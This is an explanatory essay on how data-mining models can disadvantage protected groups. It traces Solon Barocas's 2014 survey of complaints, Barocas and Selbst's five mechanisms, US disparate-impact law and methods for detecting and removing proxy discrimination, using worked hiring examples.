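# Discrimination in Data Mining: the Debate Solon Barocas Mapped and the Remedies It Produced

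## How a model learns from past records, and what the law calls discrimination

Data mining uses computers to find patterns in past records and applies those patterns to predict or decide new cases. Employers use it to rank job applicants, lenders to judge who will repay, and police forces to choose where to patrol. The predictions can disadvantage a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. This can happen even when nobody intends it, and people who agree that something has gone wrong often disagree about what. The researcher Solon Barocas sorted their conflicting complaints in a 2014 essay. In 2016, he and the lawyer Andrew Selbst traced the disadvantage to particular steps in building a model. To follow the dispute, readers need a rough idea of those steps and of what discrimination means in US law, the setting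 for much of the debate.

### From old records to a new decision

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, how a hiring model is made. An employer wants "good" employees, but a computer can't use that description until someone replaces it with a target variable, the measurable quantity that the model will predict. This might be sales, a supervisor's rating, or length of employment. Different people would count as good employees under each measure, and reasonable employers disagree over which to use. In his lecture slides, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), Barocas made the same point about the "ideal customer", who could be the person most likely to click on an ad or the person who will bring in the most profit. He thought this choice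 could matter far more than the accuracy of the resulting predictions.

A hypothetical employer settles for the most readily available measure, its own past decisions to hire or reject applicants. It has records on 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B.

| | Applicants | Hired | Rejected | Share hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Group B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
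| Both | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |

These records are the training data, the past examples from which the model learns. Each has a label, its value for the target variable, which here is "hired" or "rejected". Each also has features, the recorded attributes the model may use to make its prediction, such as years of experience or a test score. Suppose that, as a precaution, the employer deletes the column that shows each applicant's group.

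A person can train a model with a single feature by hand. Suppose 80 of the 200 applicants held a trade certificate and the firm hired 60 of them, while it hired 30 of the 120 without one. The trained model is then just two scores, 0.75 for anyone with the certificate and 0.25 for anyone without. Real models use many more features. In one common design, the program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Nobody specifies beforehand which features matter. The score still means roughly how often the firm hired applicants with similar features.

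To turn scores into decisions, the employer has to set a cut-off, which will depend on how many vacancies there are and how much a bad hire costs. With a cut-off of 0.5, the certificate model accepts every certificate holder and rejects everyone else, which agrees with the firm's old verdict in 150 of the 200 cases. It would accept everybody at 0.2 and nobody at 0.8.

A new applicant with a certificate now gets the job because three-quarters of earlier holders did. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) call this step a "leap of faith", because the institution has found a pattern in the aggregate and acts as if this individual will follow it. The practice is much older than the computer. They say early successes in insurance pricing and financial risk assessment encouraged institutions to decide this way.

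### Errors and base rates

A model can make two kinds of error about a person. A false positive is a favourable prediction about someone who lacks the predicted quality, such as a recruit who cannot do the job. A false negative is an unfavourable prediction about someone who has it, such as a rejected applicant who would have done the job well. Raising the cut-off generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. To compare groups, one converts the counts of these errors into rates. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the firm rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it hires.

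Both rates depend on a fact that the 200 records do not contain. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, here the share that could do the job. The firm knows whom it hired. It never saw the rejected applicants at work. So the same hiring record is compatible with very different facts. Suppose, for instance, that half of each group could do the job, and that the firm's verdicts fell like this:

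| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable, hired | 45 | 25 |
| Suitable, rejected (false negatives) | 5 | 25 |
| Unsuitable, hired (false positives) | 15 | 5 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 35 | 45 |

The firm turned away 10 percent of the suitable applicants in group A and 50 percent of those in group B. It also hired 30 percent of the unsuitable applicants in group A, but only 10 percent of those in group B.

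Or suppose that 60 people in group A and 30 in group B could do the job, perhaps because group B had worse schools, and that the firm hired exactly those 90. The hiring totals would be the same as before, but the firm would have made no errors. Much of the debate over data mining is about which of these situations produced a given set of records. The rest is about whether the difference in hiring is acceptable even when there were no errors.

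Analysts usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels, so the test cannot show whether the labels themselves are biased. If half of each group was suitable, a model that copied the firm's verdicts perfectly would get a perfect score while rejecting half the suitable people in group B. Barocas argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that because analysts treat the training data as the truth when they check a model, one that has learned past prejudice will appear to perform well.

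### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Regulators therefore often begin with a cruder measure, comparing groups' selection rates, which they can do without knowing who was suitable. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. For the invented firm, the rates are 60 percent and 30 percent. The difference between them, called the selection-rate gap, is 30 percentage points, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5.

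The usual test for that ratio in the United States is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the regulations as published by the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths, or 80 percent, of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The firm's ratio of 0.5 is well below that threshold. If the firm had split the same 90 hires 50 to 40, its ratio would have been exactly 0.8. *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the EEOC's official questions and answers, works through a case with the same two rates, 48 hires from 80 white applicants and 12 from 40 Black applicants, and concludes that adverse impact "is usually indicated".

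The agencies call the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and it can mislead in both directions. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio of the selection rates is two-thirds, which fails the test, but four hires are too few to show anything. In another of the EEOC's illustrations, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of non-Hispanic whites nationwide. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is about 0.94 and easily passes. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. Sample size is not much of a concern for the invented firm. If both groups had had the same chance of a job, a gap of 30 points among 200 people would occur less than once in ten thousand times.

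The rule may not last much longer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to consider race to avoid legal trouble. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC put their rescission on its list of planned rules, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

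### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law defines discrimination in two ways, and the four-fifths rule applies to only one of them. In employment, both come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Disparate treatment means discriminating on purpose or by using the protected characteristic itself. An employer who throws out the applications from group B commits it. An employer who sets a lower cut-off for group B to even out the numbers selected ordinarily commits it too.

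Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

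Congress wrote the idea into Title VII in 1991, and a case that gets as far as trial now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel sets out from the statute:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. Against the invented firm, this would be the 60 and 30 percent, tied to whatever part of the hiring process produced them.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
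3. If the employer manages that, the complainant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. A practical test of the work might, for example, find good recruits as reliably as the certificate does and let more of group B through.

Authorities disagree about how good the alternative has to be. Under the Guidelines, an employer choosing between two procedures that are "substantially equally valid" should use the one with the lesser impact. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the statute as requiring an equally effective alternative, and it would also demand less of employers at the second step. Its opinion does not bind the courts, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns employers that they can still face liability for disparate impact.

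Trying to avoid liability under one doctrine can also create liability under the other. New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam for firefighters, saw that white candidates had done better than the rest, and discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact had it used them.

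The doctrines reflect two principles about what discrimination law is for. One is anticlassification, which means that decisions must not sort people by protected group. Its adherents object to a lower cut-off for group B as much as to a higher one, whatever the motive.

Antisubordination is the principle that the law should reduce the lasting disadvantage of certain groups. Its adherents worry about any practice that keeps such a group disadvantaged, even one that ignores group membership, and they are more willing to allow measures that consider membership in order to help the group.

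### Judging people by resemblance

Data mining fits all this awkwardly, because its purpose is to tell people apart by their statistical resemblance to earlier people. If 55 of the 80 certificate holders came from group A and 25 from group B, the model with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts 55 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B. The gap is still 30 points, and the ratio is slightly worse at 0.45, even though the employer deleted the group column before training. The certificate is a proxy, a feature that partly reveals membership of a protected group. An applicant who holds one has a 69 percent chance of coming from group A, compared with 50 percent for a random applicant.

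A lawyer would find little evidence of disparate treatment here, because nobody set out to exclude group B or consulted the group column. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that this sort of discrimination almost always emerges from the process without any programmer choosing it, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court.

Disparate impact looks more promising, since it requires no intent and 0.45 is well below four-fifths. But under the Guidelines, an employer can defend a selection procedure with data showing that it is "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important elements of job performance, and a trained model is built from correlations. The strength of this defense depends heavily on the target variable. The certificate model predicts the firm's own past verdicts, so the employer would still have to show that those verdicts were related to good work. An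 employer whose model predicted sales would probably have an easier time.

The principles do not clearly settle the cases either. Supporters of anticlassification can accept sorting by certificate, but they must say how closely a feature may correlate with group membership before using it amounts to sorting by group. Supporters of antisubordination will object to the 30-point gap, but they must explain which disadvantages count. As the Office of Legal Counsel points out in arguing for the opposite side, nearly every job qualification disadvantages some protected group.

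No decision is perfectly individualised, as Barocas remarks in his slides, using insurance as his example. An interviewer who trusts a firm handshake is also generalising from past cases, but from fewer of them and with no record of how they turned out. An objection to judging people by their resemblance to others would therefore apply to human decisions as well as to a model's. Barocas and colleagues describe discrimination, on one view, as wrongful consideration on the basis of group membership, and they add that "wrongful" is as much of a problem as "on the basis of".

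## What critics meant by discrimination: Barocas's 2014 survey

By 2014, regulators, journalists, academics and people in the data industry were all calling data mining discriminatory, but many of them meant different wrongs by it. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas examined a selection of their public comments, asking what each speaker meant by discrimination, how data mining was supposed to cause it, and why anyone should object. He wrote the short essay for a data ethics workshop at KDD 2014, a leading data-mining conference.

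### Five complaints

Alistair Croll, who chaired a series of industry conferences on big data, worried about companies guessing people's race from their tastes. *Big data is our generation's civil rights issue* (Croll, 2012) starts from a blog post in which the dating site OkCupid listed words that one race or gender used and others mostly didn't. A company could use such a list to infer a person's race from what they write or like. A lender could collect data on the music you listen to, guess your race and refuse you a loan.

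Barocas treats this as a very traditional kind of discrimination, since the lender means to exclude people and may well be breaking existing law. Data mining is only the lender's tool, but it makes the law harder to enforce. The law works largely by keeping information about group membership from decision-makers or by forbidding them to consider it, and a lender who can infer membership gets around both. Hiding intentional discrimination behind a seemingly neutral model in this way is called masking.

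Croll's article is broader than that reading. He also describes how American Express cut a customer's credit limit because other people who used their cards at the same shops had repaid badly. That example involves neither race nor any wish to exclude. His remedy would cover both cases. He wanted to tie data to permitted uses, so that a record of someone's musical taste could be used to recommend songs but not to decide on a loan, though he doubted that either encryption or legislation would achieve this.

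The researcher Kate Crawford gave an example of discrimination without intent. Boston used an app that detected potholes through residents' phones, and she warned that it would under-report potholes in poorer areas, where fewer people had smartphones. The harm still falls disproportionately on protected groups, but a skewed sample causes it. Barocas thought the effects could be as bad as those Croll feared, or worse.

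David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to mistaken inferences that could harm anybody, whether or not they belong to a protected group. His example, which Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times, is of someone who spends a few hours reading about deep fat fryers online, perhaps to choose a present or write a report for cooking school. A data miner could take the search as a sign of an unhealthy habit, and that conclusion could reach a health insurer or an employer. Edith Ramirez, who chaired the FTC, similarly objected to "inferences or correlations that may be unwarranted". Barocas found this argument extremely common among privacy and consumer advocates, partly because mistakes are much easier to object to. He noticed that Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, began by warning how much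 tracking data reveals about people's politics, religion and health, and ended by warning that companies might get it wrong.

Julie Brill, an FTC commissioner, would object even if the company were right about the fryer. She was partly concerned that consumers rarely know what companies hold on them or how they use it. Barocas also saw a threat to shared risk. Suppose one of ten people will need treatment costing $10,000 and nobody can tell which. Each can pay $1,000 for insurance and all are covered. If the insurer can pick out the person who will fall ill, the other nine have no reason to contribute. Croll, who also feared that lenders would guess race from music, made this point about accurate predictions in another post. He wrote that "our social safety net is woven on uncertainty" and called its loss perhaps the biggest threat of a data-driven world. Barocas admits in a footnote that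 Brill's case is not strictly data mining, because a company with direct access to someone's health records does not need to infer anything.

The law professor Jason Schultz criticized predictive policing, in which police send patrols where a model forecasts crime. The police find more crime there because they are looking for it, and the new records justify more patrols. Members of a protected group who live in those areas may then be more likely to be caught than other people who commit the same offence. Barocas distinguished this from the other criticisms because the bias comes from acting on the predictions, even if doing so seemed rational at the time.

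### Three sources and two principles

Barocas traced these complaints to three sources. The first is intent, as with the lender who hides behind a playlist. The second is a faulty process that produces seemingly avoidable errors, such as the missing potholes and the misread search for fryers. The third is sharper discernment, which covers Brill's concern and Croll's safety net. In these cases a company has become better at telling people apart, and some of them lose out even though nobody was prejudiced or mistaken.

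Barocas never says where Schultz's complaint belongs, and it does not fit neatly. Patrols distort the crime records, which sounds like a faulty process that a careful analyst could correct. But even if the forecast is right and the police rationally concentrate patrols in a district with more crime, an offender there can still be more likely to be caught than one elsewhere. *Hazarding A Guess*, an earlier set of slides (Barocas, 2012), lists an equal chance of punishment for the same crime as a matter of fairness, and better forecasting would not satisfy someone who held that view.

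The complaints about intent and faulty process appeal to procedural fairness, the principle that decisions should come from a sound and unprejudiced procedure. Barocas considered this the dominant idea in discrimination law. Complaints about sharper discernment appeal to distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with the jobs, loans and insurance. Under this principle, even a fair procedure may produce outcomes unequal enough to need compensating. The closest legal doctrine is disparate impact, though many people dispute that it is meant to redistribute anything.

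This pair resembles anticlassification and antisubordination but does not match them exactly. Someone the insurer misjudges because of a fryer has a complaint about procedure, although nobody sorted people by group. The patient who loses cheap insurance may not belong to a protected group.

Barocas observed that commentators switched between the principles to suit the case, and predicted that they would find this harder as it became clear that the principles call for very different policies. The hypothetical employer with the 30-point gap shows why. If it had wrongly rejected suitable people from group B, supporters of both principles would welcome better evidence about who could do the job. But if it had hired exactly the people who could do the job, better evidence would satisfy supporters of fair procedure while leaving the gap that supporters of the other principle object to. To close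 the gap, the employer would have to do something else, such as train more people from group B or lower the cut-off for them, and many supporters of fair procedure oppose lowering the cut-off. More data could also fix the problem Vladeck raised about the fryer while worsening the one Brill raised.

The survey is weak evidence of how commentators in general were thinking, because Barocas chose the remarks and took Vladeck's from a journalist's paraphrase. The remarks show that people used "discrimination" in several senses, but not how common each sense was. A person can consistently hold both principles, as Croll seems to have done, but the difficulty comes when someone has to pick a remedy.

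### Who had said it before

The debate Barocas mapped had begun long before his survey. In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described a discriminatory process that sorts people "on the basis of their estimated value or worth" (quoted in Crawford 2022, *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort*). Virgilio (2022), in *A Turn to Gandy From Inside The Panoptic Sort*, traces the idea through a 1995 essay called "It's discrimination, stupid" to a 2009 book on rational discrimination and cumulative disadvantage. Gandy cared less about privacy than about categories that people cannot get out of. He also argued that findings about past behaviour may not last, which makes them a poor basis for such important judgments. He was more pessimistic than Barocas about remedies, and thought the system could not be put to any better use.

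Barocas cited Gandy's 1993 and 2009 books in slides he presented in 2012 at a forum of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He cited them when discussing discrimination that is neither erroneous nor unlawful, and he also suggested that concern for fairness might require a shift from procedural fairness to distributive justice. He had therefore made the central distinction of the 2014 essay nearly two years earlier. The essay does not cite Gandy, perhaps because Barocas was surveying the popular debate.

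Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had classified the causes of bias earlier, in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They distinguished bias that designers carry over from society, bias that arises from technical constraints, and bias that emerges when people use a system in circumstances its designers had not planned for. They were writing about computer systems of all kinds, not mainly about models trained on past decisions.

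Computer scientists had meanwhile begun using data mining to look for discrimination. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, proposed searching past decisions for discriminatory rules, and the three, all at the University of Pisa, explained the method at greater length two years later. A rule says that people with certain attributes receive a certain decision, and its confidence is the share of those people for whom this is true. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, give an invented example:

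- If a person lives in New York, the lender puts them in the bad-credit class. Confidence: 25 percent.
- If a person is Black and lives in New York, the lender puts them in the bad-credit class. Confidence: 75 percent.

Dividing 75 by 25 gives 3, so adding race to the rule triples its confidence. The analyst decides beforehand how large a ratio to tolerate, and with a threshold of 3 this rule counts as discriminatory. The software makes the same comparison for many combinations of group and circumstances. This matters because discrimination can be limited to a small part of the records. For example, a lender might treat women no worse than men overall but rarely give older women a car loan.

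The method can also work when the records do not include race. Suppose the lender puts 95 percent of people from one neighbourhood in the bad-credit class, and census data show that 80 percent of the residents are Black. Out of 100 residents, 80 are Black and only five are outside the bad-credit class. Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents, or about 94 percent, are in that class. That is more than three and a half times the rate for the whole city. This is why Pedreschi and colleagues warned that deleting the sensitive attributes is not enough when someone has other background knowledge.

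A high ratio does not show why the lender decided as it did, and Ruggieri and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule is not necessarily evidence of discrimination. An analyst can narrow the comparison, for instance to New Yorkers with similar savings, but only if the lender recorded savings. Choosing the threshold is a legal or political judgment that the software cannot make. Ruggieri and colleagues did, however, warn that if employers have been refusing pregnant women certain jobs, a program trained on records of those decisions may find the pattern and turn it into a general rule.

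### From complaints to mechanisms, 2014 to 2016

The US government took up the subject in the same year as the survey. President Obama ordered a 90-day review of big data, and the resulting report made six recommendations, including expanding technical expertise to stop discrimination. According to *White House Publishes Report on "Big Data and Future of Privacy"* (2014), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the White House called it a significant finding that big data analytics could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections". In October, civil rights groups and researchers met in Washington for a conference, described in Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2014).

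Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt then organised a workshop in Montreal on 12 December, at one of the main machine-learning conferences, and presented it as a response to the White House's call for research. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* lists the questions they posed, including how to remove discriminatory bias while keeping a model accurate, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and how to test whether an existing model complies with a policy.

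The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had built models in the advertising industry, wrote about the day's workshop in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on mathbabe. She recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew. The first of the Pisa papers had come out three years earlier. People had been working on the problem without knowing of one another, and the workshop brought together computer scientists, lawyers and policy people.

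Two of the talks reflect different principles in Barocas's survey. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. As O'Neil noted, this would not show whether the algorithm itself was fair. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues suggested ranking people only against others in their own group. A mathematics department that wanted 40 percent of its graduate students to be women would rank women and men separately and make offers to those at the top of each list. On mathbabe, O'Neil called this essentially affirmative action and approved of it because women are systematically undervalued. That is a complaint about error, but the method would produce 40 percent whatever caused the original gap. O'Neil, a well-informed participant, was thus still moving easily between the principles four months after Barocas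 had predicted that this would get harder.

By then Barocas and Selbst had also drafted a much longer legal essay, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They posted the first version, which the survey cites, online on 11 August 2014, about two weeks before the data ethics workshop. The *California Law Review* published the essay in 2016. In the 2014 abstract, they wrote that scholars and policymakers had until recently thought almost exclusively about hidden intent, and that the idea of unintentional discrimination lacked a technical and theoretical foundation. That understates the Pisa group's technical work. Barocas and Selbst added an examination of how each step in building a model could disadvantage a protected group and whether Title VII would prohibit it.

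James Grimmelmann, a law professor, soon reviewed the draft for Jotwell, an online law journal. He addressed the optimists' argument that employers use race as a crude stand-in for qualities they care about, so better data would make them less racist. He replied that if race can stand in for those qualities, they can also stand in for race. O'Neil liked the essay but thought it assumed too readily that the people who build models would notice discrimination. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), another post on mathbabe, she said that her colleagues in advertising had checked only whether a model increased profit and never measured its effects on users.

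In their July 2015 testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst gave unintentional discrimination the priority that Croll had given to intent. They considered masking technically possible but less pressing, arguing that most job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from building an elaborate model to conceal it. They divided the unintentional cases into models that are "not good enough", because of a fault in the data or the process, and models that are "too good", because they accurately pick up real inequalities. Barocas had drawn much the same distinction between a faulty process and sharper discernment. Barocas and Selbst did not want employers to abandon data mining, and urged the EEOC to acquire the expertise to tell employers how to use it properly.

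The 2016 essay organises all this into five mechanisms: the choice of target variable, the training data, the choice of features, proxies and masking. This made the debate more precise, since a critic could now point to a particular step and ask someone to change it. It also narrowed the debate, because Title VII deals only with discrimination on protected grounds. The analysis therefore leaves out the shopper whom an insurer misjudges for buying a fryer and the patient whose insurer predicts too well, unless such treatment falls more heavily on a protected group.

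The table matches each of the five mechanisms to the view it best supports about what is wrong. Three of them point to avoidable error. One other view has no matching mechanism, because its supporters respond that human decision-makers discriminate more than models do.

| Mechanism | How it can disadvantage a protected group | Where the wrong lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | Someone deliberately excludes the group and hides it behind a seemingly neutral model | Acting on group membership |
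| Target variable | The employer picks a measure of success on which the group does worse | Avoidable error |
| Training data | The labels repeat past prejudice, or the records cover the group poorly | Avoidable error |
| Features | The recorded details are too coarse to pick out the group's good candidates | Avoidable error |
| Proxies | Features that really do predict the outcome also reveal group membership | Inequality, even when the model is accurate; for some critics, acting on group membership |

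## The view that the wrong is acting on group membership

Supporters of anticlassification hold that an employer or lender wrongs people by sorting them by race or sex, whatever the purpose. Nobody chooses their race, and an applicant can do nothing about a rejection based on it. A decision-maker allowed to consider race could also use it for hostile ends, and outsiders would struggle to tell a benign use from a hostile one. A flat ban avoids that problem. It protects everybody equally, so people who disagree about which groups deserve help can still agree on it.

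US law leans towards this view. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) observes that the law strongly favours decisions that are blind to protected characteristics. In lending, a federal regulation forbids creditors, with some exceptions, to take a prohibited basis into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness.

Software seems to make such a ban easier to enforce. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) recall American lawsuits from around 2008 over mortgage brokers who could add to the interest rate at their discretion. The brokers met their customers face to face, so nobody could rule out that race had influenced the price. A regulator can check that a pricing program does not use race as an input. On this view, the remaining worries are that a firm may conceal its intent or that a model may sort by group indirectly.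 The natural remedy is to withhold the protected characteristic and its obvious proxies.

### Masking

Barocas and Selbst's 2016 essay pointed out that each of the mechanisms that cause accidental discrimination can also be used on purpose. A prejudiced employer could rig a model at almost any step without mentioning race. It could skew the sample by keeping the records of group B's worst recruits and discarding those of its best. It could train the model on ratings from a supervisor known to mark group B down, and insist that they were an objective record of performance. Or it could use coarse features, recording only whether applicants hold the certificate when a list of their courses would have identified the capable people in group B who lack one. Because all of these also happen through carelessness, skewed data proves very little about intent.

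The employer could also have the model infer each applicant's group and act on the inference, as Croll feared lenders would do with musical taste. Done carefully, this would even pass a comparison of selection rates. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) imagine a bank that favours white neighbourhoods and hides this by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan, who will probably decline. Suppose the bank has 100 white and 100 Black customers, and half of each group are keen to borrow. It makes offers to the 50 keen white customers and the 50 Black customers who are not keen. Both selection rates are 50 percent, but no Black customer who is keen to borrow gets an offer.

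Barocas and Selbst replied, as they had already told the EEOC, that a prejudiced employer rarely needs to mask discrimination with a model. Rigging a model takes expertise and leaves files that a court might demand, whereas a manager can simply not call people back. This argument is convincing for an employer that has yet to build a model, but less so for a large firm that already runs one, where changing the training sample takes little effort and affects thousands of applicants. The argument is also hard to check, since successful masking would leave little evidence.

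### Why deletion does not blind a model

Withholding the group column would stop both masking and accidental sorting if the rest of the data revealed nothing about group membership, but they usually reveal a good deal. When someone can still recover membership from the remaining data after deleting the column, those data contain a redundant encoding of it.

Several features that are each weakly related to group membership can together predict it accurately. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and each feature correctly indicates a person's group 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that the features are independent among members of the same group. With three features, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so a majority vote is right about 78 percent of the time. With 15 features, it is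 right about 95 percent of the time. If each feature were right only 55 percent of the time, reaching the same accuracy would take roughly 270 features.

Real features overlap, so the gain is usually slower. People from one neighbourhood often went to the same school, so knowing the school adds less once the neighbourhood is known. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, measured the effect in records on 1,994 American communities. They removed the columns that measured race directly, leaving 90 features, and trained a model to predict violent crime. The single feature most closely associated with a community's racial make-up scored 0.73 for that association on a scale from 0 to 1, while a combination of 58 features scored 0.85.

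Those figures describe whole communities, and an individual's group can be much harder to recover. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tried to predict gender from about 9,000 applications to a computer science master's programme. Given one woman and one man, their model would rank the woman as more likely to be female 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The main predictors were details such as country of origin and research interests.

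A trained model need not guess anyone's group as a separate step. If past decisions depended on group, any feature that correlates with group helps to reproduce those decisions, so training gives it weight. Suppose the hypothetical employer, which hired 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, trains a model on those hiring decisions using only the 15 features above, and that these features are otherwise unrelated to the job. The employer hired about 58 percent of the applicants whose features indicate group A and about 32 percent of those whose features indicate group B. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepts everyone in the first set and nobody in the second, which means it accepts 95 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 90 because the model accepts every applicant whose estimated chance of being hired is above the cut-off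 and rejects every applicant below it.

Deleting group membership is harder still when a language model reads the whole application. There is no group column to remove, and a name, a student society or a turn of phrase may each reveal the applicant's group. Deleting all such clues would remove much of the application.

### What counts as using a proxy

Anyone who wants to forbid sorting people by group has to say when a model is doing it indirectly. Banning every feature that correlates with group membership would leave almost nothing to predict with. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, rejected such a ban for the risk scores used in criminal courts because nearly all the inputs correlate with race.

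Datta and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which they call proxy use. A model uses a proxy if some component of it is closely associated with group membership and also influences the decision. The component can be a single feature or an intermediate calculation that combines several. To state this formally, split the model into a part that computes some value X from the features and a part that uses X, perhaps with other features, to reach the decision. Let Z be the person's group. The association between them is

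d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(Z | X), for instance, is how uncertain one remains about the group after learning X. The association is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each perfectly reveals the other. The influence of X is the probability that a person's decision changes when one swaps in the value of X from another person, chosen at random, and leaves everything else alone. The analyst sets two thresholds, ε and δ. The model has proxy use if any component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

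The employer's certificate model has one component, the certificate. Two random applicants differ on it with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and applicants who differ on it always get different decisions, so its influence is 0.48. Its association with group is only about 0.04, so whether it counts as a proxy depends on ε, which the formula doesn't set. Yeom and colleagues adapted the definition to models that add up weighted features, and measured association as the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.09 for the certificate. They advised against setting either threshold much above 0.05, so they would probably flag it.

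The definition requires the association to run in both directions, which excludes some harmless rules. In a city with two white zip codes and two Black ones, a bank might lend only in one of each. Zip codes reveal race in this city, but you cannot infer someone's race from the fact that they qualify, so the bank's rule does not meet the definition. The definition still covers the bank that hid its preference behind offers to uninterested customers, because that bank's program contains a test for Black zip codes, and changing the result of the test changes who gets an offer.

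An outsider could not have told these two banks apart by looking for a link between race and offers. More generally, Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on how a model's outputs depend on its inputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. Their method therefore needs access to the program itself, which a rejected applicant seldom has. They also leave it to a person to judge whether a particular proxy use is wrong, since business necessity may excuse some uses.

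That judgment also matters a great deal in Yeom and colleagues' other test, which examined the Chicago police's scores of people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The researchers did not have the police model, so they trained a stand-in on 290,085 records, and it reproduced about 80 percent of the variation in the scores. They found only weak proxies for race, and much of the proxy use came from a single feature, gang membership. They considered this consistent with the claim by the model's creator to have avoided discriminatory variables. But a weak correlation with race does not show that the police recorded arrests and gang membership fairly, which a critic of the police would want to know first.

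Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared several definitions of the term and found that some writers call any feature correlated with group membership a proxy. By his account, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, speak of proxy discrimination only when a model uses a feature because of its link to the group. Tschantz warned that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label a great many features as proxies. He did not think any one definition was correct.

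### Removing what a feature borrows from the group

Prince and Schwarcz's idea suggests keeping the feature but removing the part of its predictive power that comes from group membership. Pope and Sydnor (2011) had already proposed a way to do this in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The analyst includes the protected characteristic when estimating the model, then neutralises it when making predictions.

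Suppose the employer's full records look like this:

| | Group A hired | Group B hired | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate | 45 of 55 (82%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| No certificate | 15 of 45 (33%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |

Without the group column, the certificate seems to raise an applicant's chances by 50 points. Within group A it raises them by about 48 points, and within group B by 40. The overall figure is higher partly because most holders belonged to group A, whom the firm favoured anyway. To remove that effect, the analyst ignores each applicant's actual group and averages the scores they would get as a member of group A and as a member of group B. A certificate holder now scores 0.71 instead of 0.75, and anyone else scores 0.27 instead of 0.25.

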